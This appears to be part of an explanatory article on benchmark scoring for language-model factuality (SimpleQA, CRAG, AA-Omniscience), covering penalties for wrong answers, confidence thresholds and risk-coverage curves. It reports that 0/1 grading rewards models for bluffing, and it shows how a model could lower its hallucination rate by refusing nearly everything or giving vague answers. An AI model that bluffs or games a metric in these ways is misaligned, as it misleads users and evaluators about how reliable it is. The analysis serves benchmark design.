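A model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks don't reward this. *Plain accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 60% if it declines the other 40 and about 70% if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 30 false answers.

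Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that refusing is never the best response when a grader awards only 1 or 0 and gives every refusal 0. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has a chance of being right and a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate replies from 1 to 10, and they suspected that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a system whose search finds nothing still scores better on average by guessing.

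The proof covers only the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers optimize models for these benchmarks and so teach them to bluff. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much hallucination this optimization causes.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

A benchmark can remove the incentive by subtracting points for errors. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

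*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for an answer:

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | 0 |
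| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

(The paper also lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

School examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, as those examinations did. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking partly depends on how well each model's level of caution happens to match it. Stating the threshold lets a model adjust its caution, so one model can be the best at every threshold.

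In this rule, confidence means how sure the model is that its answer is correct, so a model that is 95% sure of the 2014 title from memory should give Answer 2 even at *t* = 0.9. To reward faithfulness, the prompt would have to apply the threshold to the probability that the source supports the claim, and the grader would have to check the claim against the source.

### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. (This is not the Wei group that built SAFE.) A judge model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The two headline figures are the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score is their harmonic mean. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect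 answers and *n* questions not attempted, it equals

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Guessing can raise this score even when a model's confidence is well below the 50% threshold that Wei and colleagues give. If a guess has probability *p* of being correct, attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so guessing raises the score when *p* is above half the current F-score. At GPT-4o's F-score of 38.4%, the threshold is 19%.

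They suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative. The last two columns below show their published results in points per 100 questions, with penalties of 1 and 9 applied. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8% | −5 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4% | −23 | −509 |
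| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2% | −15 | −171 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores lower when there is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Haiku scores highest of the four models, although it answered only 5% of the questions correctly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore all four under either penalty. However, the models were not told about these penalties and might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

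Some papers use a different name for the F-score. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), which follows SimpleQA's grading, calls it "accuracy". By that definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "accuracy" on SimpleQA would be 35.0%, although it answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly.

### CRAG

CRAG, the benchmark from which Li and colleagues adapted Score_h, subtracts a point for each error. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, collected 4,409 questions, along with web pages and a simulated knowledge graph that a system can search. Human graders give each reply one of four scores:

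- *Perfect* (1): correct, with no hallucinated content.
- *Acceptable* (0.5): useful, with minor errors that do not harm its usefulness.
- *Missing* (0): a refusal, an empty reply or a request to clarify the question.
- *Incorrect* (−1): wrong or irrelevant.

The average score is called *truthfulness*. The automatic version merges the top two grades and awards 1 for both. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If the top two grades are scored separately and the model can give an "acceptable" answer at best, this threshold rises to two thirds.

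Accuracy and truthfulness scores can move in opposite directions. The table shows automatic grades for two models, first without sources and then with simple retrieval systems.

| Model and sources | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, none | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, web | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, web (more pages) and graph | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
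| Llama 3 70B, none | 32.3% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, web | 35.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, web (more pages) and graph | 40.6% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 9.1% |

Without sources, Llama and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but Llama gave more than twice as many wrong answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was given web pages, its refusals fell by 17 points, while its correct answers rose by only 2 points and its wrong answers by 15. Yang and colleagues attribute the additional wrong answers to irrelevant search results. Llama had refused less often without sources, and retrieval improved both its accuracy and its truthfulness.

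Despite its name and its retrieved sources, truthfulness measures correctness, not faithfulness, because the grader compares each reply with the reference answer.

### The three numbers of AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a benchmark that reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a combined score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A judge model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Then:

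- *Accuracy* = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- *Hallucination rate* = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- *Index* = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty is 1, so its threshold is 50%. It is called the Net Score in the current version of the benchmark.

Models get no documents or search tools, so their answers have no source to be faithful to. All three numbers measure recall of facts, so they reflect factuality rather than faithfulness.

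The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, instead of declining or answering partially. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. The three numbers are linked, so any two of them give the third. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H* as fractions:

Index = 100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*))

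### A high rate from few errors, a low rate from few answers

On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67. The difference between them is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. Since 21% of its replies were not correct, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

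The model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, but a reader who sees only the 57% might conclude that more than half of what it says is false. A model with the same share of wrong answers but an accuracy of 40% would have a hallucination rate of only 20%. The denominator is the number of questions not answered correctly, so it shrinks as accuracy rises, and each remaining error raises the rate more.

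The opposite misreading involves MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. It had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model's index was −1 and that it declined "the vast majority" of the questions. By the formula above, these two figures imply an accuracy between 0% and 1%, so the model must have declined or only partially answered at least 97% of the questions.

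A user misread this figure in a discussion on the model page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*. The user asked why the model was beating the leading models, called the result "SOTA level of truth telling" (state of the art), and offered to add it to the model's description. The developers replied that a small model can get such a rate by refusing often, and that readers should consider it alongside accuracy and the answer rate. They had chosen not to advertise the result.

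The table shows each type of reply from five models as a share of all questions. The wrong and remaining shares come from the published figures and are approximate. MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy, the indexes for GPT-5 and the hallucination rates for Fable and Qwen are also approximate. Fable's scores are not comparable with the others because version 1.1 has different questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
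|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | 15% | 82% | −53 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | 22% | −12 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0–1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | −1 |

MiniCPM5-2B shows how much the denominator matters even for a model that attempts some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly. It therefore failed to give a fully correct answer to about 72% of the questions it attempted, although its hallucination rate was only 22%. Qwen3.5 9B gave twice as many correct answers but more than three times as many wrong ones.

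### Scoring well by refusing

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. When the benchmark launched, an index of 0 would have placed fourth among 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this but considered blanket refusal rare in practice, because the most cautious model at the time still attempted 42% of the questions. Six months later, MiniCPM5-1B declined nearly every question. Its index was −1, while some similarly small models that usually guessed scored between −83 and −89.

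A model that refuses every question scores zero on the index, which is a weaker result now that the best models score well above that. The top score on the original questions rose from 4.8 at launch in November 2025 to 33 by March 2026, on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, and to 44 by September. If models are ranked by hallucination rate alone, one that refuses every question still gets a perfect score.

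Refusing to answer also earns points in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and "1 − hallucination rate" a weight of 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that refused everything would get 5 of these 15 points, compared with about 10 for Claude Fable 5.2.

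The combined score can fall when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of the 3,000 current questions right and 360 wrong and declines 270, which matches Fable's approximate figures. It gets 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 57.1%, a total of 10.04. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises to 60% because the same 360 errors are divided by 600 instead of 630. The total falls to 10.00. The Net Score doesn't have this fault and rises from 67 to 68.

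A model can also lower its hallucination rate by giving vague answers. If it replies "25" instead of "24.8", which could be wrong, and the grader marks the reply partially correct, the reply counts in the denominator but not the numerator.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

The simplest safeguard is to publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers together, plus the share of partial answers if the grading allows them. Readers can then compute any of the rates above and easily spot a model that refuses often. For systems that work from documents, the report should also separate questions that the source answers from those it doesn't, as PFaithBench does, because a refusal is a mistake only when the source contains the answer.

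The full set of shares describes a model at just one level of caution. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how its error rate would change at other levels. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, an evaluator has the model answer every question, ranks the answers by a confidence score, and computes the risk for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The confidence score can be one of the uncertainty measures from the previous section.

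Suppose ten answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Four points on the curve are:

| Answers kept | Coverage | Risk | Total with penalty 1 | Total with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 4 | −4 |
| 8 | 80% | 25% | 4 | −12 |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 2 | −30 |

Of these four options, keeping six or eight answers is best for a user who loses one point per error, and keeping three is best for a user who loses nine points. Both users can choose from the same curve. Refusing every question gains nothing because it gives zero coverage.

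Single points can also be informative. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 25% of the questions and was wrong on 79% of those, while o1-preview answered 91% and was wrong on 53%. A more cautious model should make fewer errors per answer, but Haiku made more. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers overall only because it answered so few questions, and it therefore scored better under the fixed penalty of 9.

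A curve requires a confidence score that ranks answers well, and the model's own wording ranks them poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Treating hedged answers as refusals would help slightly if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, because hedged answers lose points on average. With a penalty of 9, the unhedged answers would still lose about three points each on average.

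To test whether a model can adjust its own caution, an evaluator asks the same questions with the stated confidence target *t* at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and checks whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call success on this test *behavioral calibration* and leave open whether existing models have it. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. If a model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it loses an average of two points on each of those answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9.

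### Objections to fixed penalties

No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong drug dose can kill someone while a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application, but argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the instructions state it. That resolves the complaint about fairness to developers, but the ranking may still change at the penalty that matters to a particular user. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's replies on the current board would score about −29. Gemini 4 Argon, whose hallucination rate is 4%, would score higher even if its accuracy were only 15%.

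Three grades are also too few, because a date that is one day off and an invented court case both count as wrong, and a useful hedge or a clarifying question has no grade of its own. Kalai and colleagues concede this too, calling the scheme "a false trichotomy", though they consider it better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

The treatment of incomplete answers matters most for faithfulness. Applied to the Lou Seal question, the schemes give these results:

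| | Answer | Accuracy | SimpleQA grade | CRAG | AA-Omniscience index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 0 | Incorrect | 0.5 or −1 | 0 or −1 |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 1 | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 0 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | "I don't know." | 0 | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 0 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Under SimpleQA's instructions, "Malia" is incorrect when the question asks for the names of both of Barack Obama's children, so Answer 1 would also be incorrect. It is the best answer that the three triples allow, but a penalty for incorrect answers could place it below "I don't know". A reply that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted under the same instructions, so "2010 and 2012, but I'm not sure about other years" would probably avoid the penalty.

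Large penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have flaws, such as ambiguous wording or a second right answer. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of them, it would score 94 out of 100 with a penalty of 1 and only 70 with a penalty of 9.

### Adoption in 2026

Artificial Analysis, which evaluates models but doesn't build them, is the clearest adopter so far. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index added AA-Omniscience and dropped three older tests, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. One of them, MMLU-Pro, gives no credit for declining to answer.

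The change is partial. In version 5.0.1, HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, has the same 10% weight as accuracy on AA-Omniscience. HLE-Diamond's prompt includes a request for a confidence score, but the ranking uses only the share of correct answers. Outside the index, the company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey tests faithfulness by checking each document a model writes against the case files and giving no credit for work with a material hallucination. But zero is also the lowest possible score, so a model that submits doubtful work scores no lower than one that submits nothing.

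There is less evidence of adoption by the laboratories that build models. Several of the researchers behind the confidence-target proposal work at OpenAI. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that a factuality benchmark from Google reports a "hedging rate". This rate shows how often a model avoids answering, but publishing it does not by itself penalize a wrong answer more than a refusal.
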